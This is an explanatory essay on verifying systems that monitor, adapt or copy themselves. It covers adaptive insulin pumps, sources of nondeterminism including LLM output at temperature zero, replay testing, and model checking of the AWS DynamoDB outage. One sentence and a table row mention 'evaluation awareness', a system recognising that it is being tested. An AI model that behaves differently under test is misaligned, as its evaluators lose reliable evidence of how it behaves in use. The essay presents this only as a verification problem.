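# Verifying engineered systems that monitor, change and copy themselves

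## What it means for a machine to monitor, change or copy itself

Some engineered systems monitor their own condition, change their own settings or structure while they run, or make working copies of themselves. Engineers call these abilities self-awareness, self-adaptation and self-reproduction. Versions of the first two exist in factory machines, data centres and AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using software tools). Self-reproduction exists in some software but is otherwise mostly theoretical. All of these abilities make it harder to show that a system is fit to use, because engineers developed the usual methods for machines that keep the same design and respond the same way to the same input.

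Verification, validation and assurance mean different things in engineering, though people use them interchangeably in ordinary speech. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means showing that it does what its users need in its real setting. A medical pump that meets its specification but has an alarm too quiet for its elderly users to hear passes verification and fails validation. *Assurance* is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, and also the work of producing that confidence. Engineers often set out the grounds for this confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

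### What ordinary verification takes for granted

An insulin pump is a small computerised device that delivers insulin into the fatty tissue under the skin. A simple pump follows a fixed schedule of hourly rates. To test one, a tester sets a rate of 1.0 unit an hour, collects the insulin and compares the amount with the requirement, then repeats the measurement with a weak battery, a nearly empty reservoir and a cold room. If every dose falls within tolerance, the tester concludes that pumps of this design will give patients the right dose.

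The conclusion goes well beyond the measurements, so it depends on four assumptions: the pump's design stays as it was on the bench, the same setting in the same conditions gives the same dose, behaviour on the bench is a fair guide to behaviour in the patient, and every pump that leaves the factory matches the one tested.

No real pump satisfies all this perfectly, since parts wear and patients replace the reservoir and tubing every few days. But the deviations are small and mostly slow, and engineers handle them with tolerances and maintenance. *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bellman, Landauer and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as traditionally relying on fully understanding how a system behaves within an assumed operating envelope. An envelope is the set of states or configurations within which somebody has shown a system to be acceptable.

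Bellman and colleagues also use the pump to ask what happens when a device with a fixed design works exactly as designed, but in conditions its designers did not foresee. In 2017 a recall in the United States covered more than 400,000 implanted pacemakers because attackers might have been able to alter their programming. Switching a device off is not always a solution, since a patient may depend on it to stay alive. In their account, a regulator can therefore either certify a device only when its designers can anticipate all its operating conditions, or require real-time monitoring of the device and its behaviour. They lean towards monitoring inside the device, because a remote monitor adds communication overhead and another way in for attackers. They grant that a purpose-built design can in principle always beat a generic adaptive one, and they do not argue that insulin pumps should monitor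 themselves today. Still, they make a reasonable case for taking the self-properties seriously even in high-risk devices, where the first instinct is to forbid them.

### Self-awareness

In engineering, self-awareness is a system's ability to build and use knowledge of its own state, behaviour, goals and situation. Systems can be self-aware to different degrees, and *Self-aware Computing Systems* (Lewis, 2017) traces the usual scale to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Lewis and his colleagues adapted Neisser's levels of human self-awareness for computers.

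The lowest level of the scale is awareness of stimuli, as when a pump with a glucose sensor registers a reading and responds to it. Interaction-awareness adds knowledge of how the system and its surroundings affect each other, so the pump can tell a change that followed its own dose from one that did not. Time-awareness adds knowledge of the past and forecasts of the future. A goal-aware system holds its objectives in a form it can reason about, such as a target glucose range that it must balance against battery life. The highest level is meta-self-awareness, or awareness of one's own awareness. A pump at this level would track how accurate its forecasts are and change how it makes them.

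Memory is the feature of this scale that matters most to a verifier. A pump at the lowest level gives the same dose for the same reading, but from time-awareness upwards the dose can depend on what the pump has recorded, so identical readings can produce different doses. Lewis points out that a collection of components can be self-aware as a whole even though none of them has a view of the whole, so there may also be no single part to inspect. An observer who infers another system's level of self-awareness from its behaviour can also be wrong, a risk that Bellman and colleagues raise for systems that have to cooperate with unfamiliar systems.

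They also see a difficulty with the models that verifiers rely on. Model checking, which explores the possible states of a mathematical model of a system, normally starts from a model that an engineer wrote beforehand. A self-aware system's capabilities and resources can change at any time, so the system would have to keep relearning the model while it runs. The evidence would then depend on the accuracy of a model that did not exist when the engineers approved the design.

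A machine does not need to be conscious to monitor, change or copy itself. In *Self-awareness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Esterle, Dutt and colleagues (2023) complain that public debate conflates self-awareness in the engineering sense with consciousness. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt claimed that his perceptron, an early neural network, could be conscious of its existence, and some sixty years later the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. On their account, the engineering property requires one or more reflective loops, through which information about the system feeds back into its behaviour and goals. A machine can have such loops whether or not it has any experiences. They also cite Lewis and Sarkadi's argument that typical AI designs, including feed-forward neural networks, lacked these loops. That is less true of a present-day AI agent that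 reads back a log of its own steps and revises its plan, though that loop runs partly through software wrapped around the network.

### Self-adaptation

A system self-adapts when it changes its own parameters, structure or behaviour at run time (while it is operating) in response to what it observes. Definitions vary, however. In *Defining Self-adaptive Systems*, Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele (2025) started from 1,493 papers, judged 314 relevant, and found only nine whose main purpose was to define such systems formally, none of which has been widely adopted. Robert Laddaga's informal 1997 definition is still a good guide to what people usually mean: software that evaluates its own behaviour and changes it when the evaluation shows that the software is failing at its purpose or could do better.

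A loose definition would count an ordinary thermostat as self-adaptive because it switches the heating on in response to what it senses, even though its rule for switching never changes. For verification, it seems most useful to ask whether the rule that connects inputs to outputs can change while the system is in use. By this test, a thermostat that learns when the house is empty and adjusts its own set point is self-adaptive.

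*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) gives the standard picture of how a system adapts. It divides the system into a managed element, which does the ordinary work, and a manager, which repeatedly monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using shared knowledge. Researchers call this loop MAPE-K, after the initials.

Suppose the insulin pump has such a manager, which is allowed to adjust the night-time rate. In the monitoring step, it logs a glucose reading and the dose delivered every five minutes. In the analysis step, it compares the log with the patient's target range and finds that glucose fell below the range at about 4 a.m. on each of the last three nights. In the planning step, it calculates that the rate between 2 and 4 a.m. should drop from 1.0 to 0.8 units an hour, which is within the doctor's limits of 0.6 to 1.2. In the execution step, it writes the new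 rate into the schedule. The log, target range, limits and schedule make up the shared knowledge.

On the fourth night, the sensor gives the same reading at 3 a.m. as on the first, but the pump delivers insulin at 0.8 instead of 1.0. A test that expects 1.0 now fails, although the pump has no fault. Each step was deterministic, and anyone with the full log could have predicted the result, but the pump's response is now history-dependent, meaning that it depends on past inputs as well as the present one.

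How much a verifier can still establish depends on what the loop is allowed to change. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, distinguish changes to parameters, as in the pump, from changes to structure, meaning the components and the connections among them. Structural changes are usually harder to anticipate, since they can create combinations of parts that the designers never examined.

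A deeper distinction is between changing the managed element and changing the manager. *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* (Niederquell, 2018) describes a proposal by Christian Krupitzer and colleagues to reserve "self-improvement" for changes to the adaptation logic, the rules by which the manager chooses its changes. The broader term *self-modification* covers systems that change their own code, model weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) or adaptation logic. While the pump's planning rules stay fixed, a verifier can examine whether any log could lead them outside the doctor's limits. But if the pump can learn new planning rules, it may no longer be using the ones the verifier examined.

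### Self-reproduction

Self-reproduction means that a system makes a working copy of itself, either exact or with variations. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this in principle.

### Where the ideas came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from a problem in office computing. In a manifesto of October 2001, IBM warned that software had grown too complex for people to manage. Applications ran to tens of millions of lines of code and needed skilled staff to install, tune and maintain them. That March, Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, had proposed computers that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. He called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Self-knowledge was part of the idea from the start, and Lewis quotes Horn's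 requirement that "to be autonomic, a computing system needs to know itself."

Kephart and Chess, both at IBM, published the programme's best-known statement two years later. They listed four aspects of self-management: self-configuration, self-optimisation, self-healing and self-protection. In one of their examples, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three is at fault, and sends a report to a developer.

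The system in this story does part of its own verification, so somebody has to verify its tests and diagnosis as well. Kephart and Chess expected verification to be especially hard in large systems that span several organisations, because designers would be less able to anticipate the environment. They also thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. One of their suggestions was to run a new component in the live system alongside an established one that does a similar job.

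Later researchers added many more words beginning with "self-", which Mazeiar Salehie and Ladan Tahvildari arranged in 2009 into what Niederquell summarises as a hierarchy. General properties such as self-adaptiveness and self-management are at the top, IBM's four aspects are in the middle, and self-awareness and context-awareness (knowledge of the surroundings) are at the bottom. The bottom two correspond to the sources of change named in Salehie's University of Waterloo thesis (2009), the software's "self" and its "context". If the ordering is right, a verifier has reason to start at the bottom, because a pump with a drifting sensor can give the wrong dose even if its planning software works correctly.

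The most elaborate scheme for physical machines covers cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical processes. The design researcher Imre Horváth and colleagues sorted these systems into five generations in 2017, and *Designing next-generation cyber-physical systems* describes the scheme. Generation zero allows no variation at run time, and the first generation regulates and tunes itself by feedback. The second is aware of itself and adapts itself. The third would develop several models of the world and evolve from one stable arrangement to another. Only the fourth would reproduce itself, and it would also make critical decisions autonomously and be able to set new objectives.

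*A Review of the Principles of Designing Smart Cyber-Physical Systems for Run-Time Adaptation* (Tavčar and Horváth, 2019) gives examples of the first to fourth generations of cyber-physical systems. The first-generation example is a computer-controlled machine tool that adjusts its cutting speed within a known range. The second is a flight control system that chooses among modes prepared in advance, including a simple, validated mode and one for flying with a failed engine. The third is a robot that learns better movements within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. One imagined example of the fourth generation is a swarm of factory robots that allocate tasks among themselves, where the designers cannot know in advance how the system will adapt.

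### What is in use and what is proposed

When Tavčar and Horváth surveyed the field in 2018, second-generation systems were coming into everyday use in manufacturing, although the two found information on only a limited number of adaptive systems in daily operation. They judged the theory and technology for the fourth generation premature. They also cite a count of publications on Industry 4.0, the programme for networked and adaptive factories, in which 95.1% described laboratory experiments and 4.9% an industrial application. Verification was one of the obstacles. Safety-critical systems such as flight control had to operate deterministically, as their makers had validated them, and the validation procedures dated from when machines were deterministic.

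Those findings are eight years old and concern physical equipment. Software was already more advanced. Niederquell's examples of adaptation include phones that switch from the mobile network to Wi-Fi and data centres that start backup systems when a server fails. AI agents that revise their own plans have since become commercial products. Software that changes its own adaptation logic is rarer in systems on which lives depend.

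Self-reproducing physical machines remain a proposal. *Designing next-generation cyber-physical systems* places them in the far future and leaves open whether they are realistic. It ties reproduction to something like human intelligence, but that link looks doubtful outside robotics. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s without such intelligence, so software verification already has to account for copying.

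| Property | What it changes in the system | Assumption of ordinary verification that it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The stored knowledge of itself and its situation on which its responses depend | The same input gives the same response; if the system can recognise a test, also that behaviour on the bench is a fair guide to behaviour in use |
| Self-adaptation | Its parameters, structure or behaviour while it runs | The design in service is the design that the tester examined |
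| Self-modification (a kind of self-adaptation) | Its code, model weights or adaptation logic | The rules that govern its changes stay as the verifier found them |
| Self-reproduction | The number of systems in service and, where copies vary, their design | Every unit in service comes from a known source and matches the one examined |

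## Finding out why the behaviour varies

Suppose a verifier gives an insulin pump the same glucose reading twice and gets two different doses. What to do next depends on the cause. If the difference is due to chance, repeating the test will show how often each dose occurs. If it is due to the pump's stored log, repeating the test from the same log will always give the same dose and will not show how the pump behaves with a log from a different week.

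### Five causes of variation

Most definitions of determinism start from a system's state, meaning everything stored in the system that can affect what it does next. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) defines a system as deterministic when its current state and input allow only one next state. When outputs still vary, the cause may be an open choice, chance, sensitivity to small differences, dependence on the past, or ignorance of the design or environment. Real systems often have several of these causes at once.

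Open choices arise where a specification leaves something undecided. The pump's specification may not state which input the pump handles first when a glucose reading and a button press arrive together. Edwards explains in *On Determinism* that the C programming language leaves open the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so two compilers can turn the same source code into programs that give different results. A model of such a system is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several outcomes and assigns them no probabilities. The verifier then has to show that every outcome is acceptable. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) treats the open choices as an opponent's moves in a two-player game against the controller.

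When engineers do know the probabilities, they can use a stochastic model and write the requirement as a probability. If the pump's radio link loses one glucose reading in a thousand, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a billion, provided the losses are independent. They may well not be, because radio interference tends to come in bursts. Many adaptive systems involve both open choices and known probabilities, and Markov decision processes are a standard way to model the combination.

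A deterministic system can also be hard to predict, because small differences grow. An error that doubles at every step is about a thousand times larger after ten steps. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) traces the discovery of such behaviour to Henri Poincaré's work on differential equations and gives the weather as an example. In software, a small difference can change the result at once. If an alarm sounds above 9.0, readings of 8.99 and 9.01 have opposite results, even if the sensor is not accurate enough to tell them apart. In such cases the verifier needs a limit on the input error and evidence that the system responds acceptably to any error within that limit.

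A system's behaviour can seem random when its designers don't know what is causing it to vary. Suppose a patient with an insulin pump starts taking steroids, which raise blood glucose, and a dose that worked last week stops working. The designers never modelled steroids, so the pump's results seem random to them. They cannot estimate the probability of failure for this patient from a failure rate measured among patients who do not take steroids. They have to learn more about the environment or restrict where people may use the pump.

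Most published classifications divide uncertainty more coarsely. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies and describes the traditional split between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from natural variability, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge. In principle, better knowledge can reduce only the epistemic part. The same source can count as either. For example, changeable weather is aleatoric, but it becomes epistemic if the designers modelled it badly or tested the system in too few conditions.

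*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) summarises a scheme that classifies uncertainty in self-adaptive systems by its location, nature, level, source and time of emergence. The sources include models, goals, resources, the environment, the managed system and the adaptation functions themselves, so the scheme is a useful checklist of places to look. However, Mahdavi Hezavehi adopts Danny Weyns's definition of uncertainty, which concerns how confident one can be in the system's adaptation decisions. A verifier's problem is somewhat different, because it may come from missing information. For example, the pump that lowered its own night-time rate is unpredictable only to someone who doesn't have its log.

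### When the past changes the answer

Even an alarm with a short memory can respond differently to the same reading, depending on the readings before it. Suppose it sounds when a glucose reading exceeds 1.5 times the mean of the previous three. After three readings of 6 millimoles per litre, the threshold is 9, so a reading of 10 triggers the alarm. After three readings of 8, the threshold is 12, so a reading of 10 does not trigger it.

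The variation disappears once the verifier counts the previous three readings as part of the input. The alarm is then a fixed function of four numbers, and it sounds when the newest reading is more than half the sum of the previous three. A tester therefore has to try sequences of readings, some of which expose a fault that single readings would not. If glucose rises through 6, 6, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 16, the alarm never sounds, because each new reading also raises the threshold. The patient's glucose is now far above normal, so the alarm fails validation even though it meets its specification and passes verification.

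Testing is manageable when behaviour depends on three stored readings, but adaptation can make it depend on a much longer history. If a system chooses among four configurations at each of ten adaptation points, it can follow 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 different sequences of configurations. Testing them all at one minute each would take almost two years.

Some systems need fewer tests. There are four cases to examine if behaviour depends only on the present configuration, and sixteen if it also depends on the one before. A proof that a system discards everything except the last two configurations would reduce a million cases to sixteen, so finding out how much of the past a system keeps is worth a lot of effort.

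### What monitoring, adapting and copying add

A self-model acts as a hidden input. Suppose the pump estimates how far its glucose sensor has drifted and corrects for the drift. Two pumps with the same software and the same reading will deliver different doses if their drift estimates differ, so a tester who sets only the reading does not control the dose. The self-model may also include an estimate of whether the system is being tested. AI researchers call this problem evaluation awareness.

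Adaptation changes the function under test. The pump's dose is a function *f*(*x*, *θ*) of the reading *x* and the pump's current settings *θ*. An adaptation rule *g* computes new settings from the old settings and the latest reading, so *θ*<sub>new</sub> = *g*(*θ*, *x*). If *g* is fixed, the verifier can treat *θ* as stored state and study *f* and *g* together as one larger system with a fixed design. If the system can also modify *g*, the verifier could in principle count *g* as part of the state too, but the possible states would then include every rule the system might write for itself.

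Tavčar, Duhovnik and Horváth (2020), in *From Validation of Medical Devices towards Validation of Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that conventional validation expects predefined outputs for specific inputs, whereas smart cyber-physical systems run a second cycle of learning and adapting alongside the ordinary control cycle. They conclude that such systems are not fully deterministic. This is a fair warning to testers, but it seems too quick as an explanation of why the behaviour varies. Some of the variation may depend on the system's history, in which case a tester can reproduce it exactly by restoring the stored state.

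When a system copies itself, the number of systems grows, and even an exact copy starts to differ from the original once each adapts to its own surroundings. Two copies with ten adaptation points each have about a trillion possible joint histories. If the copies also exchange messages, the order in which those messages arrive can vary too. In *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems*, Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021) point out that actors, which are software components that interact by sending messages, allow nondeterminism and are harder to test rigorously unless something constrains their interactions.

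### Why a language model at temperature zero still varies

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the software then usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

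Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which they are supposed to choose the most likely token at each step. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

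The underlying cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a computer that rounds every result to three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

He and colleagues attribute the variation in language models' output to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its long sums, so rounding differs between a busy server and a quiet one. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which is higher, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. Many engineers had assumed that the order of addition varied because a graphics processor's parallel cores finish in an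 unpredictable sequence. He and colleagues reject this explanation for language models. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

So the variation comes from two of the causes above. Users do not know how busy the server is, and the model's output is sensitive to tiny numerical differences. The remedy was to rewrite the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This change made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed the system down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

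Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) qualified this explanation in *BlockLock*, finding that outputs could vary even when the server processed one request alone. They traced this to the default attention software on an Nvidia H100 processor. In one run, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed the rest of the output. When they disabled that software, repeated runs matched exactly. They therefore distinguish repeat variation, where the same calculation gives different results, from configuration variation, where a change in batch size or layout alters the calculation.

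Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that making each operation give the same result at any batch size may not be enough, because the server may choose between different versions of the operation according to the batch. They also found that, with the standard settings of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, changing only the load changed the answer, and not just its wording, for 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. For agents, the equivalent risk is a different action. Qi and colleagues report that 2 of 188 test queries produced a different function call (an instruction to a software tool) when the layout of the batch changed.

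The overhead of reproducibility has been falling, although the published figures come from different models, workloads and baselines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on the batch-invariant approach within days, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting overhead at about 34%. According to *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant operations can still cut a server's throughput by up to 74%, and full batch invariance is stronger than necessary because a server can pad its batches to a fixed shape instead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly and, only for requests that need a reproducible answer, checks it and redoes the parts that fail. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.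 They tuned Detent for each load in advance to get the lower figures.

Reproducibility lets a verifier repeat a failure and look for its cause, but it doesn't make the answers correct. A reproducible model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked the same question, and may still give a different one if the user rewords it.

### A replay procedure

Programmers already use a simple form of replay. In record/replay testing, which *Determinism in software engineering* describes, they save the output of one version of a program and compare later runs with it. To diagnose variation, a verifier can hold everything fixed and then release one factor at a time:

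1. Record a run in full: the inputs and their timing, the stored state at the start, the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) and the exact software version, including any model weights and adaptation rules.
2. Replay the run several times with all of these fixed. If the outputs still differ, something missing from the record is affecting them. Find it, add it to the record and start again.
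3. Change only the stored state, for example by loading the state from another day. A different output means that the system is history-dependent.
4. Restore the state and change only the seed. A different output means that the software makes random choices, and further runs can estimate how often each one occurs.
5. Restore the seed and change only the software version. A different output means that the design has changed, whether through an update or through self-modification.
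6. Restore the version and change the input by less than the sensor's own error. A large change in the output means that the system is sensitive to small differences.

The pump from the previous section lowered its night-time rate from 1.0 to 0.8 units an hour after three nights of low glucose. When the verifier replays the first night, the rate at 3 a.m. is always 1.0, but it becomes 0.8 if they load the stored state from the fourth night and change nothing else. Changing the seed or slightly changing the reading has no effect. The schedule in the stored state therefore explains the difference, and the verifier can then examine the rule that wrote it.

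The second step is usually the hardest, because software has many inputs that are easy to overlook. Edwards notes that a model of a C program normally leaves out factors such as the time of day, the type and speed of the processor, and the load on the operating system. Even a program that does only one thing at a time can vary if it goes through the entries of a hash table, a common way of storing data, because their order may differ between runs. *Verifying Determinism in Sequential Programs* (2021) offers a method for proving that a program is free of such effects, whereas most tools only compare the outputs of particular runs.

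Xin and colleagues list the factors that determine a language model's output, and a verifier can adopt their list almost unchanged. The factors are the prompt, the seed, the model's code and weights, the deployment (including the serving software, the processor and how many processors share the work), the settings that fix which operations the server uses, and the state of the batch. An AI agent's output also depends on what its tools returned and on any notes it has kept from earlier tasks. The verifier therefore has to record the tool results and play them back, because a fresh web search during the replay could return different information.

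Releasing one factor at a time will miss causes that act only in combination. For instance, the seed may have no effect until the stored state puts the pump into a mode where it tries new settings at random. Releasing factors in pairs is worthwhile when single changes find nothing. A few identical replays are also weak evidence. Ten runs of the Feynman prompt would miss the 8-in-1,000 split at the 103rd token about 92% of the time.

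Replay has another limitation with physical systems, because their outputs affect their later inputs. In the recorded run, each glucose reading depended partly on the insulin the pump had already delivered. If a replay delivers a different dose at 3 a.m., the recorded reading for 4 a.m. no longer shows how the patient would have responded. The replay is valid only up to the first difference in dose. After that, the verifier needs a simulated patient, and the results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

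### Whether determinism belongs to the machine or the model

The computer scientist Edward Lee would object to asking whether the pump is deterministic. In *Determinism*, Lee (2021) argues that only a model can be deterministic, and that the term does not apply to the physical machine the model describes. The same machine can have a deterministic model and a nondeterministic one, depending on what each model's author counts as an input and as behaviour, and defining behaviour requires defining an observer. He thinks physics does not settle the matter either, because Newton's laws allow nondeterminism and one can interpret quantum physics as a deterministic model. In slides from 2016, Lee credits the general idea to the engineer Hermann Kopetz and extends it to timeliness and reliability.

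Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab point out that a language-model server is deterministic if its input is defined as the complete set of requests it is processing, but the same server is nondeterministic if its input is defined as one user's request. A company that runs its own server can use the first definition and control the load during a test, while a customer of a public service can use only the second.

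Edwards gives a definition that makes the point precise. He divides the inputs into those that a model accounts for, *i*, and everything else in the environment, *e*. He divides the results in the same way, into the outputs that the model accounts for and all other behaviour, *b*. If *s* is the specification and *c* is a choice that somebody makes in implementing it, the model is deterministic when

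*p*(*s*, *c*)(*i*, *e*) = (*d*(*s*, *i*), *b*).

On the left, *p* stands for the finished system running. On the right, the outputs that count are a function *d* of the specification and the listed inputs alone. The implementation and the environment may affect only *b*. If the pump's output is the dose to the nearest 0.05 units, small differences in its motor's timing belong to *b* and do not matter. The same pump is nondeterministic if the output includes the exact moment of delivery.

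The claim that a system is deterministic is therefore incomplete until someone lists the system's inputs and outputs. The replay procedure is a way to find out which inputs belong on the list. Lee's argument does not make the variation less real, because a patient who gets 0.8 units instead of 1.0 has received a different dose under every model.

Some researchers do not go as far as Lee. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) also treats determinism and probability as properties of models, except in systems strongly influenced by theoretical limits such as quantum mechanics, where it considers probability inherent. *Cyber Physical Games* (2024) asserts that cyber-physical systems can never be free of nondeterminism at the smallest scale, but leaves open whether engineers can ignore it at larger scales. This dispute seems to matter little when the requirement is to deliver a dose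 within a stated tolerance.

The practical question is whether a machine can match a deterministic model closely enough to be useful. Lee's earlier *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* is optimistic. It concedes that these systems combine deterministic models in ways that lose the determinism, but cites two projects, on precise timing in processors and in distributed systems, as proof that engineers can preserve it. Self-adaptation makes this harder because the model's list of inputs can go out of date. If the pump starts using the time since the last meal to set a dose, a model without that input stops being deterministic, even though nobody has edited it.

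### How much the environment matters

In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), writing for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, name uncertainty and context as the two main difficulties. The uncertainty they emphasise is ignorance of the environment, including conditions that nobody anticipated. They would call a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, even if it is intelligent, because the plant controls what the robot can encounter. This suggests that a verifier should worry more about where a system works than about self-properties such as the ability to adapt.

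The environment can make behaviour vary without any self-awareness or adaptation. A pump with a fixed schedule would also fail to control glucose during a course of steroids, and the language model's answers varied because of other people's requests. But the environment and the self-properties can act together, because adaptation can preserve the effect of unusual conditions after they have ended. A pump with a fixed schedule delivers the same rate before, during and after the steroids. An adaptive pump may learn a higher night-time rate during the treatment and keep delivering it after the patient stops, when that rate could push glucose dangerously low. A verifier who replayed only the readings from the night of the failure would miss the cause, which is in the log from several weeks earlier.

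## Checking the adaptation logic before deployment

A verifier might have approved every rate that the adaptive pump used during and after the steroid treatment. The fault would be in the rule that moved the pump from one rate to another, so a verifier who examined only the individual rates would miss it. Engineers can check that rule before any patient uses the pump, as long as the rule stays fixed.

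### Stating a claim that survives change

A requirement such as "the pump delivers 1.0 units an hour at 3 a.m." becomes false the first time the pump adapts that rate. A useful requirement has to remain meaningful after changes nobody has seen yet. Engineers can do this by writing separate requirements for the configurations, the transitions between them and the adaptation logic.

They might require a rate between 0.6 and 1.2 units an hour in every configuration. For the transitions, they might require that the pump neither repeat nor skip a dose while it rewrites its schedule. A pump that has written half of a new schedule is in neither the old configuration nor the new one, so the rate requirement does not cover it. For the adaptation logic, they might require the pump to reconsider a raised rate within two nights of the readings returning to normal. Checking this last requirement would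 have exposed the steroid problem if somebody had specified it.

Ji Zhang and Betty Cheng formalised such claims in *Model-Based Development of Dynamically Adaptive Software* (2006). According to *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019), Zhang and Cheng modelled adaptive programs as Petri nets, diagrams in which moving tokens show which steps can happen next, and translated the models automatically into running programs. They distinguished local invariants, which hold within one configuration, from global invariants, which hold throughout, including during a change. Their requirements included that the program tolerate the loss of two packets throughout its execution and that it eventually apply any adaptation that is triggered.

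They wrote these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment" and F means "now or later", so the requirement that every triggered adaptation is eventually applied becomes G(*triggered* → F *applied*).

Tolerating packet loss is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and a single recorded run can refute it. Eventually applying an adaptation is a liveness property, meaning that something good happens at some point. No finite test can refute it, because the adaptation might still come after the test ends. A pump that applied every change a year late would satisfy it, so a verifier will usually want a time limit, which also makes the requirement testable.

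A proof about the model is only useful if the program behaves like the model. Zhang and Cheng used tests derived from the model to check that it does. *A Formal Approach to Providing Assurance to Dynamically Adaptive Software* (Zhang, 2007) argues that assurance has to cover requirements analysis, design and implementation.

A system has to loosen some requirements when conditions are bad. RELAX, a requirements language that Jon Whittle and colleagues published in 2009, lets engineers mark which requirements must always hold and which the system may loosen. An engineer might write that the pump sends readings to the patient's phone at intervals "as close as possible to" five minutes. The language interprets such phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a requirement can be partly satisfied. An interval of 5 minutes might score 1, an interval of 20 minutes might score 0, and intervals in between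 would get intermediate scores. The verifier needs a limit like the 20 minutes, because without one, a pump that sent one reading a day could still count as partly satisfying the requirement.

### Model checking and the AWS outage of October 2025

A model checker, the program that explores a model's possible states, follows four basic steps:

1. An engineer describes the system with a set of variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them.
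2. The engineer writes the property in a temporal logic.
3. The tool finds every state that is one step from the start, then every state one step from those, and continues until no new states appear.
4. If a state breaks the property, the tool prints the path that led there, called a counterexample. For a liveness property, it looks for a loop that the system could follow forever without the required event.

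If the tool finishes without finding a counterexample, the property holds in the model for every possible order of events. This is the main advantage over testing when several components act at once, because testing covers only the orders that occur during the tests.

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, shows how much the order can matter. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, new connections to the database service DynamoDB began to fail in AWS's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB recovered by 2:40 a.m., but other services were affected until that afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that managed DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that translates names into machines' numerical addresses.

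The automation resembled an adaptation loop with its planning and execution split between independent programs. A DNS Planner monitored the health and capacity of the load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming traffic, and regularly produced a new plan for directing traffic to them. Three DNS Enactors in separate locations applied the plans, so the system could survive losing any one of them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. It then updated the service's endpoints, the names customers connect to, one by one.

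The failure went as follows, with invented plan numbers:

1. The first Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than the current plan and starts to apply it, but meets unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produces many newer plans. The second Enactor takes plan 150 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 150.
4. The first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's regional endpoint and overwrites plan 150 with plan 100. Its earlier check is now out of date.
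5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and the endpoint loses all its addresses.

The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS then switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

A model checker could have found this sequence if somebody had given it a suitable property. At least three would have worked:

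| Property | Step that breaks it | Likely effect of satisfying this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| No Enactor replaces a plan with an older one | 4 | Plan 150 stays in use and there is no outage |
| The clean-up never deletes a plan that is in use | 5 | The endpoint keeps working with old addresses until the next update |
| From every reachable state, an Enactor can still apply a newer plan | 5 | The outage ends when the next plan arrives |

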